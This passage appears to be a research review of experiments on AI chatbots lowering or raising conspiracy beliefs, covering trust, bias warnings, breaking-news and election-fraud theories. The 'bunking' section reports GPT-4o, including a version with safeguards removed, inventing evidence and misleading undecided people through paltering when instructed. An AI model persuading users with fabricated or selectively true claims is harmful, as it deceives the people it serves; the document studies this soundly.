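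A further analysis partly addresses this worry. Among people who had the same version of the dialogue, belief fell by 4.9 points more for each additional standard deviation of factual rebuttal in the AI's opening message (2.3 to 7.3), and by 3.2 points more for each additional standard deviation of citing sources and experts (1.4 to 5.2). Stories, rapport and appeals to empathy made almost no difference, although a more flexible statistical model found a small negative association for appeals to empathy. However, nobody randomised the strategies.

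Participants' own explanations are consistent with these results. Most of those whose belief fell credited the AI's facts and logic, and few mentioned its expertise or trustworthiness. Those whose belief did not change complained of too little depth or evidence, and some said the AI was biased. People often don't know what changed their minds, so their explanations are supporting evidence at best.

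Some findings fit the content explanation only loosely. If the conversations work by giving people new information, those who have already heard many arguments against their theory should respond less, but they responded about as much as everyone else. Costello and colleagues suggest that the counterarguments people hear in daily life are generic, whereas the AI's are detailed and address the person's own reasons. This is plausible, but they did not measure whether the AI's arguments were new to participants. People who thought the counterarguments they had heard were weak did respond less, perhaps because their theories were harder to refute or because they dismiss opposing evidence in general.

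### Who the participant thinks is speaking

People who trust AI more tend to change their beliefs more after these conversations. Costello and colleagues combined their second experiment with the two from 2024, giving 2,594 participants, and found that each step up a seven-point scale of trust in AI went with an extra 2.1 points of belief change (1.1 to 3.2). They conclude that trust may help modestly but is not necessary. "Modestly" seems too weak, because extending their fitted line to the ends of the scale gives an effect of roughly 7 points among the most distrustful people and 20 among the most trusting. But people who trust AI may differ in other ways, and might be easier for anyone to persuade.

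To test whether people's beliefs about the speaker matter, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had 955 people discuss a belief with GPT-4o for two rounds. They told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that it was an "expert", and they varied whether the model's tone was neutral or human-like. Neither the label nor the tone made a significant difference.

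In a comment at the end, 45% of the expert group indicated that they took the expert for a person, while 21% suspected an AI and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI did not change the result. Dropout is a bigger concern, since 47.5% of the expert group left before the end, against 42.7% of the AI group. But assuming that nobody who left had changed their mind also gave the same result.

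Boissin and colleagues report a Bayes factor of more than 500,000 in favour of no effect. This is less decisive than it sounds, because it compares a model containing six terms for speaker, tone and their interactions with a model containing none of them, and every term that explains nothing raises the figure. It also doesn't measure how small the effect of the speaker's identity is.

The experiment shows that the effect doesn't depend on the speaker being a machine. But people tend to respect both of the sources it compared, so it didn't test whether they would respond as well to a source they regarded as ignorant or biased.

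The same study also tested the method on beliefs that most experts reject but that involve no conspiracy, such as pseudoscientific claims. Belief in these fell by 5 points, compared with 10 for conspiracy theories. Only people who named no conspiracy theory discussed these other beliefs, so the gap may be due to differences between the two groups of people as much as to the type of belief.

Suspicion of political bias weakens the effect. For *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic view that most academic economists reject, for instance that tax cuts pay for themselves or that each immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer for citizens. Participants discussed that view with GPT-4.1, which had instructions to persuade them truthfully. Before the conversation, some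 read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A stronger version of this warning added political facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him with Donald Trump or the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi, whichever the participant was likely to dislike.

Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The heavy warning made this fall 28% smaller (16% to 40%) and the light one made it 23% smaller (9% to 35%). The share of firm believers who completely reversed their view dropped from 34% to 22% with the heavy warning. Both partisan warnings also reduced persuasion more than a general notice that AI systems can be biased, so bias against one's own side seems to be what matters.

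These percentages may be somewhat too low. There was no control conversation, and participants had to agree at least moderately with the misconception to take part, so some of the 1.20 points is probably regression to the mean. If regression accounted for 0.2 points, the heavy warning would still have removed only 34% of the real effect.

DiGiuseppe and Robison also found that people who had read the heavy warning wrote more in the conversations and argued back more. The warning therefore seems to have changed how people treated the arguments. This means source and content are not fully separate explanations, because an argument is less persuasive to a reader who is looking for flaws in it.

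This result is compatible with the disclosed-aim result in *Just the Facts*, although the two seem to conflict. A 28% reduction in that experiment would have been about 3 points, and its interval included a loss of up to 6 points. The warnings also differed. Learning that someone wants to persuade you is less alarming than learning that they are on the other side, and the topics here were political.

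Trust in a source usually builds up over time. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this with questions about physics, probability and logic that have a correct answer. Participants discussed five questions in turn with an AI adviser that argued for an answer chosen by the researchers. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the adviser 67% of the time if it was always right and 21% of the time if it was always wrong. Without that feedback, the adviser persuaded them 38% of the time if it was always right and 48% of the time if it was always wrong.

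People in these experiments evidently could not tell good arguments from bad ones by reading them. According to the content explanation, people respond to what looks like relevant evidence. That evidence does not have to be true, and an AI can also argue for false claims.

Jones and colleagues also found that participants relied on AI advisers more than on human ones, 83% of the time against 65%. The human advisers in the reasoning experiment were other participants who wrote their own arguments, so the AI's arguments may have been better. The finding is therefore compatible with that of Boissin and colleagues, who used the same model to write the text and changed only the label.

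### One message instead of a conversation

The second *Just the Facts* experiment tested whether the dialogue format matters, with 903 people and the newer model GPT-5.2. Some had the standard three-round dialogue, and others read a single message that the AI had written in answer to their stated reasons. Compared with a control conversation, the dialogue lowered belief by 13.1 points (9.7 to 16.5) and the single message by 10.3 (6.9 to 13.7), or about 79% of the dialogue's effect (58% to 101%). The back-and-forth probably adds something, as it did in the large British study, where conversation worked better than static text, but one good reply produced most of the effect.

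Dialogue may have a larger advantage over a single message when beliefs are entrenched. Among people who rated their theory as unusually important to them (a standard deviation above average), the dialogue lowered belief by an estimated 11.0 points and the single message by 6.7. When many of their friends and family shared the theory, the figures were 10.7 and 6.0. However, the tests of whether the dialogue's advantage grows with commitment were not statistically significant, so the data can't establish that it does. A larger sample would be worthwhile, since debunkers most want to reach committed believers.

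*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear benefit from conversation. In two experiments, with 1,862 and 1,819 Americans, GPT-4 argued against people's views on immigration or on how schools should handle controversial topics. It used a generic message, a message tailored to the person, a six-turn persuasive conversation, or a six-turn motivational interview, a counselling technique that draws out a person's own reasons for changing. The researchers expected the effects to grow in that order, but the first three moved attitudes by similar amounts, about 2.5 to 4 points. The interview was often the weakest, and on immigration it had no statistically significant effect.

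The interviewing AI offered no information or arguments of its own, much like the AI in the no-facts dialogue. It persuaded people poorly on a different kind of question, which supports the view that a chatbot persuades mainly by giving people information or arguments to consider.

The other null results are weaker evidence that there is no difference. Argyle and colleagues could detect only differences of about 1.5 points or more, which is around half of a 3-point effect. If a single message kept 79% of the effect here too, the gap would be about 0.6 points, too small for their experiments to detect.

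Their tailoring also differed from that in debunking dialogues. The model knew each person's age, religion, occupation, party and other background details, but not why they held their opinion. Such details give an AI little help in answering a specific claim about, for example, jet fuel. In *Just the Facts*, the single message and every version of the dialogue responded to the participant's own reasons. Neither experiment included a generic rebuttal of the same theory by the same model, which would show how much responding to those reasons contributes.

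### The objection from communication research

Some communication scholars doubt that experiments like these can explain persuasion. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) argue that trials of short-term attitude change treat the chatbot as a fixed stimulus, like a leaflet, even though every conversation is different. They also say that researchers neglect what users think they are talking to. One user may see the chatbot as a neutral encyclopedia and another as a company's mouthpiece, and they will react differently to the same reply. An effect that researchers credit to good arguments might come from these preconceptions instead.

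Wardle and colleagues closely read the transcripts from the 2024 experiments, paying particular attention to people who resisted. Some of these participants treated the chatbot as a gullible person. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows". The researchers call this negative anthropomorphism, in which the user attributes human failings to the machine and then uses them as reasons to dismiss it. Other participants objected that liberals program all chatbots, or lost their temper.

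Random assignment gave every version of the chatbot a similar mix of participants who saw AI as a neutral encyclopedia and participants who saw it as a corporate mouthpiece, so these views can't explain why the no-facts version did so much worse. Each conversation was different, but this is not a great problem, because the researchers randomised the AI's instructions and the results show the average effect of a chatbot following them. Wardle and colleagues noticed that the 2024 chatbot often used techniques from motivational interviewing, such as affirming what people said and reflecting it back. The transcripts alone could not show whether those techniques helped, but judging by the inform-only and short-reply versions, they added little to the immediate effect.

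The critics have a good case that how users see the AI matters. The bias warnings reduced the effect by about a quarter, even though they didn't change the model's instructions or its initial arguments. *Just the Facts* asked only one question about trust, which captures little of what a person might believe about a chatbot. The transcripts revealed specific suspicions, such as naivety, that an experiment could now manipulate as DiGiuseppe and Robison did with political bias.

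Wardle and colleagues also worry that a frustrating conversation could strengthen a belief. This could happen to some people even if belief falls on average. But an angry message doesn't show that the writer's belief has strengthened, and some ratings will rise by chance in any group. To test this, researchers would have to compare the share of people who become more certain after a debunking dialogue with the share who do so after a control conversation.

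The complaint about short-term measurement is harder to answer, because all the experiments that removed or replaced parts of the conversation measured beliefs or attitudes within minutes of it. The evidence that the change lasts for two months comes from the first 2024 experiment, which used the full dialogue. Nobody knows whether the effect of a single message or a terse, purely factual exchange would last as long. In deep canvassing on immigration, exchanging stories changed attitudes for months, while argument alone had no measurable effect. Evidence could conceivably produce the immediate fall in a conspiracy belief while the conversation around it helps the change last. A two-month follow-up of the inform-only and single-message versions would be a fairly cheap way to find out.

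## Tests on breaking news, antisemitic and election conspiracy beliefs

If debunking dialogues work mainly by supplying relevant evidence, they should work less well in the days after an assassination attempt, when there may be little evidence to supply. They should also work less well when a belief is tied to someone's party, religion or prejudices, because the person may have reasons to keep it that evidence doesn't affect. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, who ran the 2024 experiments, have since tested both situations with various co-authors.

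### Theories about events still unfolding

On 13 July 2024 a 20-year-old man shot and injured Donald Trump at a campaign rally in Pennsylvania. He left no manifesto, and investigators could not explain his motive. Within a week, half of Americans in a national survey had heard the claim that the attack was staged, and 11% believed it. On 10 September 2025 another gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at a university in Utah. More information came out about this gunman, including messages to his partner, but theories about a cover-up or Israeli involvement still spread widely.

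*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run within 11 days of each shooting. The two experiments involved 472 and 1,042 Americans who held conspiratorial views about the shooting in question. Half had a debunking dialogue of at least five rounds with one of Google's Gemini models. A quarter read a fact sheet with 15 sourced items about the shooting, and the rest debated with the AI whether cats or dogs make better companions. The models' training data predated the shootings, so their instructions included a digest of news reports that covered established facts, debunked rumours and open questions. In the Kirk experiment the model could also search the web, but 34 people still received the false claim that Kirk had not been murdered.

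The dialogue lowered belief in people's own conspiracy theories by 7.0 points after the Trump shooting and 7.5 after Kirk's death, compared with a conversation about cats and dogs. The reductions compared with the fact sheet were 5.6 points (1.5 to 9.7) and 6.5 points (3.4 to 9.5), respectively. The fact sheet alone therefore lowered belief by only about one point, although it and the AI both relied on mainstream news reports.

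*Just the Facts* comes close to testing a generic rebuttal, which the earlier experiments did not do. Costello and colleagues found that a single message answering the person's own reasons had most of the effect of a full dialogue, while a list of facts that wasn't tailored to anyone had very little effect. Tailoring probably explains much of this difference, but the list also made no argument against a conspiracy, so the difference can't be attributed to tailoring alone.

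With little evidence available about the Trump gunman, the AI used facts or logic in a smaller share of its sentences, 9.7 percentage points lower than in dialogues about old theories. It more often urged caution while little was known, asked what would count as evidence, and recommended reliable sources. After Kirk's death, it argued much as it does about old theories. People's trust in the official explanation rose by 5.1 points in the Kirk experiment but did not clearly rise in the Trump experiment, when officials had hardly any explanation to offer.

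### Why the effect is smaller than for old theories

The 7-point fall is little more than half the 13-point fall in *Just the Facts*. Scarce evidence may explain the difference, because the AI can point out that nothing supports a plot but can't explain an unknown motive or refute a claim that nobody has investigated yet. No experiment has tested this by varying how much evidence the AI has, and the effect was about the same for both shootings even though more was known about the second.

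The participants also differed. The earlier experiments admitted only people who rated their theory at 50 or more, whereas this study included people whose written answers a language model had classed as "maybe" conspiratorial. This group's average self-rating was 48.5, so many had no firm belief to begin with. In the Kirk experiment, the effect was 1.6 points larger for every additional 10 points of initial belief. At that rate, belief in a group starting 15 points higher would have fallen by about 10 points, which would account for less than half of the gap with the earlier experiments. There was no such pattern in the Trump experiment.

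However, Costello and colleagues suggest that new theories may be easier to weaken, because believers have not yet gathered much evidence for them either. If so, the lack of counterevidence reduces the AI's effect by more than the comparison with old theories implies.

Another problem with debunking theories about breaking news is that they might turn out to be true, and nobody may know in the first week. Telling people to believe a theory less is sound only if it is false, whereas advice to wait for evidence is sound either way.

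### Later events

The researchers did not ask participants about the original shooting again, so we don't know whether the 7-point falls lasted, but they did ask about later events. Two months after the first attempt on Trump, police caught a gunman hiding on Trump's property. Among the 270 believers who returned for a survey about this second incident, the odds of thinking that only a powerful few would ever know the truth were about half as high in the debunking group as in the other two groups combined (odds ratio 0.52, 0.31 to 0.84). The researchers did not register this study's analyses in advance, which leaves more room for chance findings.

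The Kirk follow-up was larger and preregistered, and its results were weaker. A month after the dialogues, 872 believers answered questions about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan. Conspiracy beliefs about it were only 0.5 points lower in the debunking group (3.3 lower to 2.4 higher). Belief in popular conspiracy theories in general was 3.3 points lower, but this difference shrank to 2.3 and lost statistical significance once the researchers adjusted for which participants had returned. People whose conspiracy beliefs about Kirk's death had fallen more tended to be less conspiratorial about the church shooting, but this is only suggestive because the study did not randomise how far each person's belief fell.

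The second assassination attempt on Trump was similar to the first, so participants may have reused what they had learned, whereas the church shooting had little in common with Kirk's death. This would explain the different results, but they could also be due to chance.

### Antisemitic conspiracy theories

The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues. In January 2025 the researchers asked 2,432 Americans, split roughly equally among Democrats, Republicans and independents, to rate six antisemitic conspiracy theories, such as the claim that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. The 1,224 people who rated at least one theory above 50, about half the sample, entered the experiment.

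People's reasons for their beliefs were too varied for one prepared rebuttal to answer. The version of the "Great Replacement" theory discussed here accuses Jewish groups of deliberately changing the make-up of the American population. Of the claims people made in support of it, 60% were each made by only one person.

The AI was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One group of participants had a debunking dialogue, and two others discussed working from home. One of those two then read that an AI had identified their belief as a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous. The dialogue lowered belief by 13.1 points compared with the control conversation (10.5 to 15.7) and by 9.3 compared with the warning (6.4 to 12.1). The warning made the experiment's aim obvious without offering any evidence, so if people were lowering their ratings to please the researchers, they should have done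 so after the warning too. The warning accounts for at most about 4 of the 13 points. A long conversation may put more pressure on people to give way than a short notice does, but that extra pressure is unlikely to explain the remaining 9.

The effect is as large as for other old theories, which suggests that evidence can weaken a belief even when it is linked to prejudice. But only 266 of these believers, about a fifth, rated Jews below 50 on a scale from unfavourable to favourable. Belief fell less among people with the least favourable views and among those who believed the antisemitic theories most strongly overall. The study is therefore better evidence about people who believe an antisemitic theory but aren't openly hostile to Jews than about committed antisemites.

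Average attitudes towards Jews improved by only 1.0 point (−0.6 to 2.5), but among the 266 people who began below 50, they improved by 7.3 points relative to the control group (3.5 to 11.2). Rabb and colleagues had planned to test whether the effect depended on initial attitudes, so this result is more credible than one from a subgroup chosen afterwards. The 266 made up a fifth of the sample, so their gain is enough to account for the whole average rise. Everyone else's attitudes apparently did not improve, perhaps because they were already favourable.

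About five weeks later, 896 participants answered again. Average belief in the debunking group had fallen from 82.3 to 67.4 during the experiment and was now 70.3, so 80% of the raw fall remained. Rabb and colleagues estimate persistence at only 49%, mainly because belief in the control group had also fallen by then, which they attribute to regression to the mean. At face value, 49% leaves about 6 of the original 13 points. The estimate comes from a model of how far each person's immediate change predicted their later change across all three groups. Random noise in the ratings would tend to lower the estimate. A direct comparison of the groups also found a lasting effect on belief.

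By the same method, 53% of the improvement in attitudes remained among people who began below 50, but here the direct comparison was not statistically significant. With so few people, a real effect of 3 or 4 points could easily go undetected.

### Election fraud

Belief fell far less in the two experiments that Hopkins, Costello and colleagues report in *Dialogues on Democracy*. Before the 2024 US presidential election, they recruited about 1,800 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Nearly nine in ten had voted for Trump in 2020. In both experiments, some participants had a debunking dialogue with GPT-4 Turbo about their particular claim. Others talked to an AI that told them they were wrong but was instructed not to give evidence or reasons. The second experiment, with 598 people, added a group who had an unrelated conversation about cats and dogs.

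In that experiment, the debunking dialogue lowered people's confidence in their own claim by 4.4 points relative to the unrelated conversation (1.8 to 7.1). Belief that fraud had changed the result fell by 3.6 points (0.8 to 6.4). In the preregistered sample, the falls were 3.1 and 2.8 points. Contradicting people without evidence did not change their confidence in their own claims, which fits the earlier finding that the AI needs facts to change beliefs. Neither experiment found a significant change in whether people expected a fair count in 2024, and the researchers report no follow-up.

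The 2024 experiments found a fall of 10.6 points among people who had chosen election fraud as their focal belief. Part of the difference may arise because Hopkins and colleagues recruited participants on Lucid, where respondents are known to be less attentive. But the 2024 team also ran a study on Lucid and found a fall of 11 points across theories. The timing may matter more, because Trump was running again and giving up the fraud claim meant conceding something about a candidate most of these people supported. No experiment has tested this explanation by repeating the dialogue at a calmer time.

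The detailed results of *Dialogues on Democracy* don't support its abstract's claim that the firmest election deniers changed most. In the first experiment, belief that fraud had changed the result fell by 4.2 points among "die-hards" and 3.3 among others, a difference well within the margin of error. In another model of the same data, the effect was smaller among people whose initial belief was stronger. A third version of the dialogue, which appealed to people's values, was no more effective than the standard one, and the researchers did not compare it with an unrelated conversation in the same experiment.

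Evidence may be able to change beliefs about election integrity by more than a few points. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) reports that a large amount of accurate, balanced information raised Republicans' confidence in US elections, and that the increase lasted.

### The three studies compared

The table shows the fall in people's own stated belief.

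| Experiment | Believers | Net of unrelated conversation | Net of the other comparison | Same belief measured later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump shooting | 472 | 7.0 points | 5.6 (fact sheet) | No |
| Kirk killing | 1,042 | 7.5 points | 6.5 (fact sheet) | No |
| Antisemitic theories | 1,224 | 13.1 points | 9.3 (warning) | Yes, after about five weeks |
| Election fraud, first experiment | 1,170 | Not tested | 4.1 (contradiction) | No |
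| Election fraud, second experiment | 598 | 4.4 points | 4.6 (contradiction) | No |

The effect on belief in antisemitic theories was about three times as large as the effect on belief in election fraud, so identity alone does not predict these results well. A belief that matters to a current political contest may be harder to change than one rooted in long-standing prejudice, but the samples and models also differed.

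Costello, Pennycook and Rand co-wrote all three studies, with two other authors on the unfolding events study, three on the antisemitism study and one on the election fraud study. The studies extend the method to new subjects, but because of this overlap they aren't independent checks on it.

### Tests by unconnected teams

Apart from the Dartmouth replications, the closest independent test is *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, by researchers at Radboud University and the University of Erfurt. The analysis included 554 British and American adults with negative views of the Covid-19 vaccine. When participants knew they were talking to an AI, belief in their Covid theory fell by 7.9 points relative to a control conversation (5.4 to 10.4). About 12% ended with a belief rating below 50, compared with fewer than 1% of the control group. Participants rated their belief again only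 once, immediately after the conversation.

Another group thought they were debating with a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, and their belief fell by 13.8 points. This seems to contradict Boissin and colleagues' finding that the label makes no difference. However, the researchers removed 87 people from this group for doubting that they were talking to a human, which left about 180. Such doubters may well be harder to persuade, and similar people stayed in the group that knew it was talking to an AI. Counting the 87 with no change in belief would make the average fall about 9 points, close to the result with the AI label.

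*Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks* (Meyer, Enders and colleagues, 2024) tested a chatbot that offered no facts but asked believers about their reasons and then their doubts. Belief fell, but no more than among people who wrote down their reasons or doubts. The researchers chose people who rated a theory from 6 to 9 out of 10 and had no group that did an unrelated task, so regression to the mean could explain some or all of the fall. The most conspiracy-minded participants did not change their beliefs, but in the 2024 experiments that presented counterevidence, even people who endorsed nearly every theory on the list became less sure.

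The master's thesis *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT* (Conway, 2025) reported a null result. Fifteen people discussed the fraud claims with ChatGPT and 10 discussed the best genre of music, and the median change was zero in both groups. This is very weak evidence against the method, because 25 people are far too few to detect an effect of 4 points. The average could also fall while the median change stays at zero, if a minority change their minds and most do not.

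A much larger election study, *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026), tested *prebunking*, which means refuting a false claim before people encounter it in full. In the two weeks before the 2024 vote, 5,432 registered voters received AI-written material, either in a chatbot conversation or as an article. Some received rebuttals of rumours about non-citizen voting or dead people on the voter rolls, while others received material on neutral topics such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read real articles that spread the rumours.

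The rebuttals lowered confidence in the rumours, and the effect was still there when 4,385 people answered again one to three weeks later. Linegar and colleagues did not select people who already believed the rumours, so the study does not test whether the AI can change an established belief. The article worked about as well as the chatbot against the rumours, but only a tenth of participants were assigned to articles, so a small difference would be hard to detect. Trust in elections also rose at first, but the researchers found no lasting gain of the same size after the vote. They suggest that the election result may have hidden any lasting effect, because voters on the winning side usually become more confident that an election was fair.

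## Experiments in which the AI argued for conspiracy theories

Debunking dialogues work mainly by supplying evidence, so a chatbot instructed to promote a false theory might argue just as well. Thomas Costello, Kellin Pelrine and other researchers tested this by comparing debunking dialogues with dialogues that promoted conspiracy theories, which they call "bunking".

The first version of their results, posted in January 2026, covered three experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The revised version covers four experiments with 3,996 Americans and adds other leading models. The first version described persuasion as symmetrical, with the AI raising belief as effectively as it lowered it. The revised version is more cautious, reporting no *consistent* advantage for truth and giving more weight to differences between the two kinds of dialogue.

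### People who had not made up their minds

In the GPT-4o experiments, participants described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and gave their reasons for and against believing it. A language model screened out answers that showed firm belief or firm rejection, and the analysis included only people who rated the theory between 25 and 75. In 2024, by contrast, Costello and colleagues had recruited people who already believed the theory they described. The new results are about how undecided people form an opinion, so we can't infer from them whether an AI could win over a firm sceptic or make a committed believer more extreme.

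Each person was then randomly assigned a promoting or a debunking dialogue, in which they could send up to ten messages. There was no control conversation, so if undecided people's ratings tend to fall by a point on their own, debunking would look a point stronger than it is and promoting a point weaker. A one-point error matters little for effects of more than 10 points, but it matters more for small differences between promoting and debunking.

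Comparing arguments for and against a conspiracy theory is also only roughly a comparison between falsehood and truth. Popular topics included the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the assassination of John F. Kennedy, but also the origin of Covid-19, on which the evidence is less settled.

### Belief rose about as far as it fell

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with most of its safeguards removed, and the second used the standard model. In both, the researchers told the AI to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to invent evidence, whichever side it was arguing. The third experiment also used the standard model, but instructed it to use only accurate arguments (a *truth constraint*).

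The researchers used two language models to check the AI's claims. One extracted the claims from the conversations, and the other, which could search the web, scored each claim from 0 (completely false) to 100 (completely true).

| Experiment | Accuracy when debunking | Accuracy when promoting | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: safeguards largely removed | 79 | 70 | Rise and fall of similar size |
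| Second: standard GPT-4o | 89 | 77 | Rise and fall of similar size |
| Third: standard GPT-4o, truth constraint | 91 | 90 | Rise of 4.8 points, fall of 11.2 |

Without the constraint, the effects in both directions were about 11 to 15 points. OpenAI's safeguards did almost nothing to stop the standard model from promoting conspiracy theories when told to. In the revised version, other leading models with ordinary safeguards also raised belief in the theories substantially, but GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to argue for them.

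The debunking AI also made inaccurate claims. In the first experiment, 10.0% of its claims scored below 40 for accuracy, compared with 19.7% of the promoting AI's claims. A professional fact-checker had found almost no false claims in the 2024 debunking dialogues, but the AI in those dialogues had no permission to invent evidence. The automated checker may also have made mistakes. The first two experiments compared two AIs that were both allowed to lie, and the promoting AI did so more often.

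The models in these experiments promoted conspiracy theories because they were instructed to, and chatbots without such instructions behave differently. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test in which popular chatbots answered 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. On average, they debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. The experiments in this section are therefore better evidence of what a company, government or campaign could do with a chatbot than of what an ordinary user will encounter today.

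### The misleading AI got better reviews

Participants in the promoting group rated the AI's arguments as stronger than participants in the debunking group did, and said the AI had given them more new information. They also rated it as more collaborative and no more biased. Trust in AI, measured with a single question before and after the dialogue, rose in both groups, but more in the promoting group. With the truth constraint, some of these differences shrank, but the promoting AI still got somewhat better ratings.

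Perhaps people prefer an AI that takes their suspicions seriously. They may also have heard fewer detailed arguments for these theories than against them, which would make what an AI arguing for them said seem newer. Whatever the reason, a company that relied on satisfaction ratings would get no warning that its chatbot was misleading people.

A friendly manner may add to the problem. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports on a study in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong. Tools for verifying the chatbot's answers made them more sceptical.

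Participants' initial trust in AI did not consistently favour debunking over promoting conspiracy theories, or the reverse. This is compatible with the earlier finding that people who trust AI more change their beliefs more after debunking. If they also change their beliefs more after the AI argues for a conspiracy theory, trust makes people easier to persuade but no better at judging which side is right.

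In all three GPT-4o experiments, the more conspiracy theories people endorsed at the start, the weaker debunking was relative to promoting. So even when the two have equal effects on average, the promoting AI can have an advantage among people most inclined to believe conspiracy theories. Average endorsement of conspiracy theories in general also rose slightly after promoting and fell slightly after debunking.

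### Similar averages, different large changes

Debunking produced more very large changes in belief than promoting did, even where the average effects were similar. Suppose that two groups of 100 people all start at 50. After promoting, 80 people rise by 15 points and 20 don't move, which gives an average rise of 12. After debunking, 20 people fall by 45 points, 30 fall by 10 and the other half don't move, which gives an average fall of 12. Nobody in the first group has moved more than 15 points, while a fifth of the second group now consider the theory almost certainly false. (These figures are invented, and the real difference need not be so extreme.)

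One possible explanation is that a single fact can sometimes rule out a theory, whereas suspicious details rarely prove one. For example, someone may drop a theory entirely after learning that a supposedly suppressed document has been public for years, while learning of three odd coincidences would give them more reason to wonder but no proof. The experiments did not test this explanation.

How reassuring the difference is depends on how sure people need to be before a belief does harm. Hardly anyone would confront a supposed conspirator if they were only 60% sure of the conspiracy, so large changes in belief matter most for that kind of harm. But a parent who is 60% sure of a conspiracy theory about vaccines might well put off a child's vaccination, and there a modest rise in belief across many people is the greater worry.

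### Correcting people afterwards

Before participants left the study, the researchers debriefed everyone whose AI had argued for a conspiracy theory. These participants first read that the AI might have given them false information, and answered questions to show they had understood. They then talked to a second AI, which had the full transcript of the first conversation and the first AI's instructions. Its task was to identify the first AI's false claims and refute each one in detail.

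After the correction, participants typically believed the theory less than they had at the start of the study. When the AI argued for the theory without the truth constraint, belief had risen by more than 10 points, so the correction must have lowered it by more than that. This makes the correction's effect at least comparable to that of an ordinary debunking dialogue.

These were close to ideal conditions for a correction. It came within minutes and addressed the exact claims the person had heard. Participants also learned that the first AI had been set up to mislead them, which probably discredited its arguments before the second AI wrote anything. Because the purpose was now obvious, some people may have lowered their ratings to show that they accepted the correction. Outside an experiment, someone would first have to find out who had been misled and what they had been told.

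Correcting all participants immediately was the ethical choice, but it means nobody knows how long the beliefs the AI had promoted would have lasted. Debunking effects have lasted for weeks or months in some experiments. Promoted beliefs might fade faster, since people will later come across contrary evidence, or they might last just as long. The researchers also didn't check weeks later whether the corrections had held.

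### Telling the AI to be accurate

The truth constraint is a simpler remedy because it acts before anyone is misled. The researchers told the AI to use every persuasive tool it had "without lying or inventing evidence", even when it was arguing for a false theory. The debunking AI had the same constraint, and its effect did not detectably change, although more persuasive versions of an AI tend to be less accurate in political conversations.

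The AI's arguments for conspiracy theories became much less persuasive. Belief rose by 4.8 points (2.8 to 6.9), less than half of the 11.2-point fall after debunking (9.0 to 13.5). The reported effect sizes, 0.23 and 0.92, differ fourfold, but the changes in points differ only a little over twofold, so the researchers must have divided by different standard deviations.

Part of the weakening came from conversations in which the AI did not argue for the theory as instructed. Another language model judged whether each conversation contained a real attempt to persuade. The AI argued for the theory in 85.4% of promoting conversations and against it in 99.3% of debunking ones. In 60 failed attempts that the researchers read, the AI often began by supporting the theory but ended up arguing against it as it brought in accurate information. Belief fell by 14.4 points (7.8 to 21.0) in the failed conversations,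 more than in the average debunking conversation, perhaps because the theories that were hardest to defend accurately were also the easiest to refute.

In the conversations where the AI did argue for the theory, belief rose by about 8 points, as the following calculation shows:

0.854 × 8.1 − 0.146 × 14.4 = 4.8.

The researchers report that the constraint reduced the promoting effect in these compliant conversations by 58% compared with the first experiment and 67% compared with the second. Those reductions look too large. If 8 points remained after a 67% reduction, the unconstrained AI would have raised belief by about 24 points, far more than debunking lowered it. The percentages fit the overall rise of 4.8 points much better, and would put the unconstrained rises at about 12 and 15 points. If they do refer to the overall rise, the constraint reduced the effect of a compliant AI by only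 about a third to a half.

The researchers also compared promoting and debunking on only the theories the AI would argue both for and against. Promoting was still weaker, by 3.2 points (0.2 to 6.1). This is the fairest test of whether truth has an advantage when both sides must be accurate, but the result is barely statistically significant. There was also no control group. If ratings drifted down by one point on their own, the true gap would be 1.2 points, because the drift would make promoting look one point weaker and debunking one point stronger.

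An AI promoting a conspiracy theory can persuade people without false claims by using true statements to mislead, which is called *paltering*. For example, it might truthfully list several odd details about an assassination and leave out the ordinary explanation for each. Even in the quarter of promoting conversations with the highest accuracy scores, belief rose by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points in the three experiments, so the AI could raise belief without many false claims. This doesn't show that false claims added nothing, because the most accurate conversations may have been about theories with more real evidence behind them.

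Paltering is also hard to detect. Jones and colleagues had people label the tactics in their transcripts of AI advisers arguing for right and wrong answers. The labellers agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other tactic. A fact-checker who checks one claim at a time could find every sentence true in a conversation that leaves the user with a false belief.

Models could prevent this by refusing outright to argue for conspiracy theories, and GPT-5.2 comes close to doing so. Refusing doesn't seem to make a model worse at debunking, since GPT-5.2 lowered belief by 13 points in *Just the Facts*. But a company can build refusal only into its own models, so someone who wants to mislead people can choose a model that complies, or one without safeguards.

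### What people were willing to post

The two kinds of dialogue differed most clearly in how they affected the mock social media posts that participants wrote, a result reported in the revised version. Debunking greatly improved the posts, while promoting had little effect on them. Although the promoting AI made undecided people more suspicious, it generally did not turn them into advocates for the theory.

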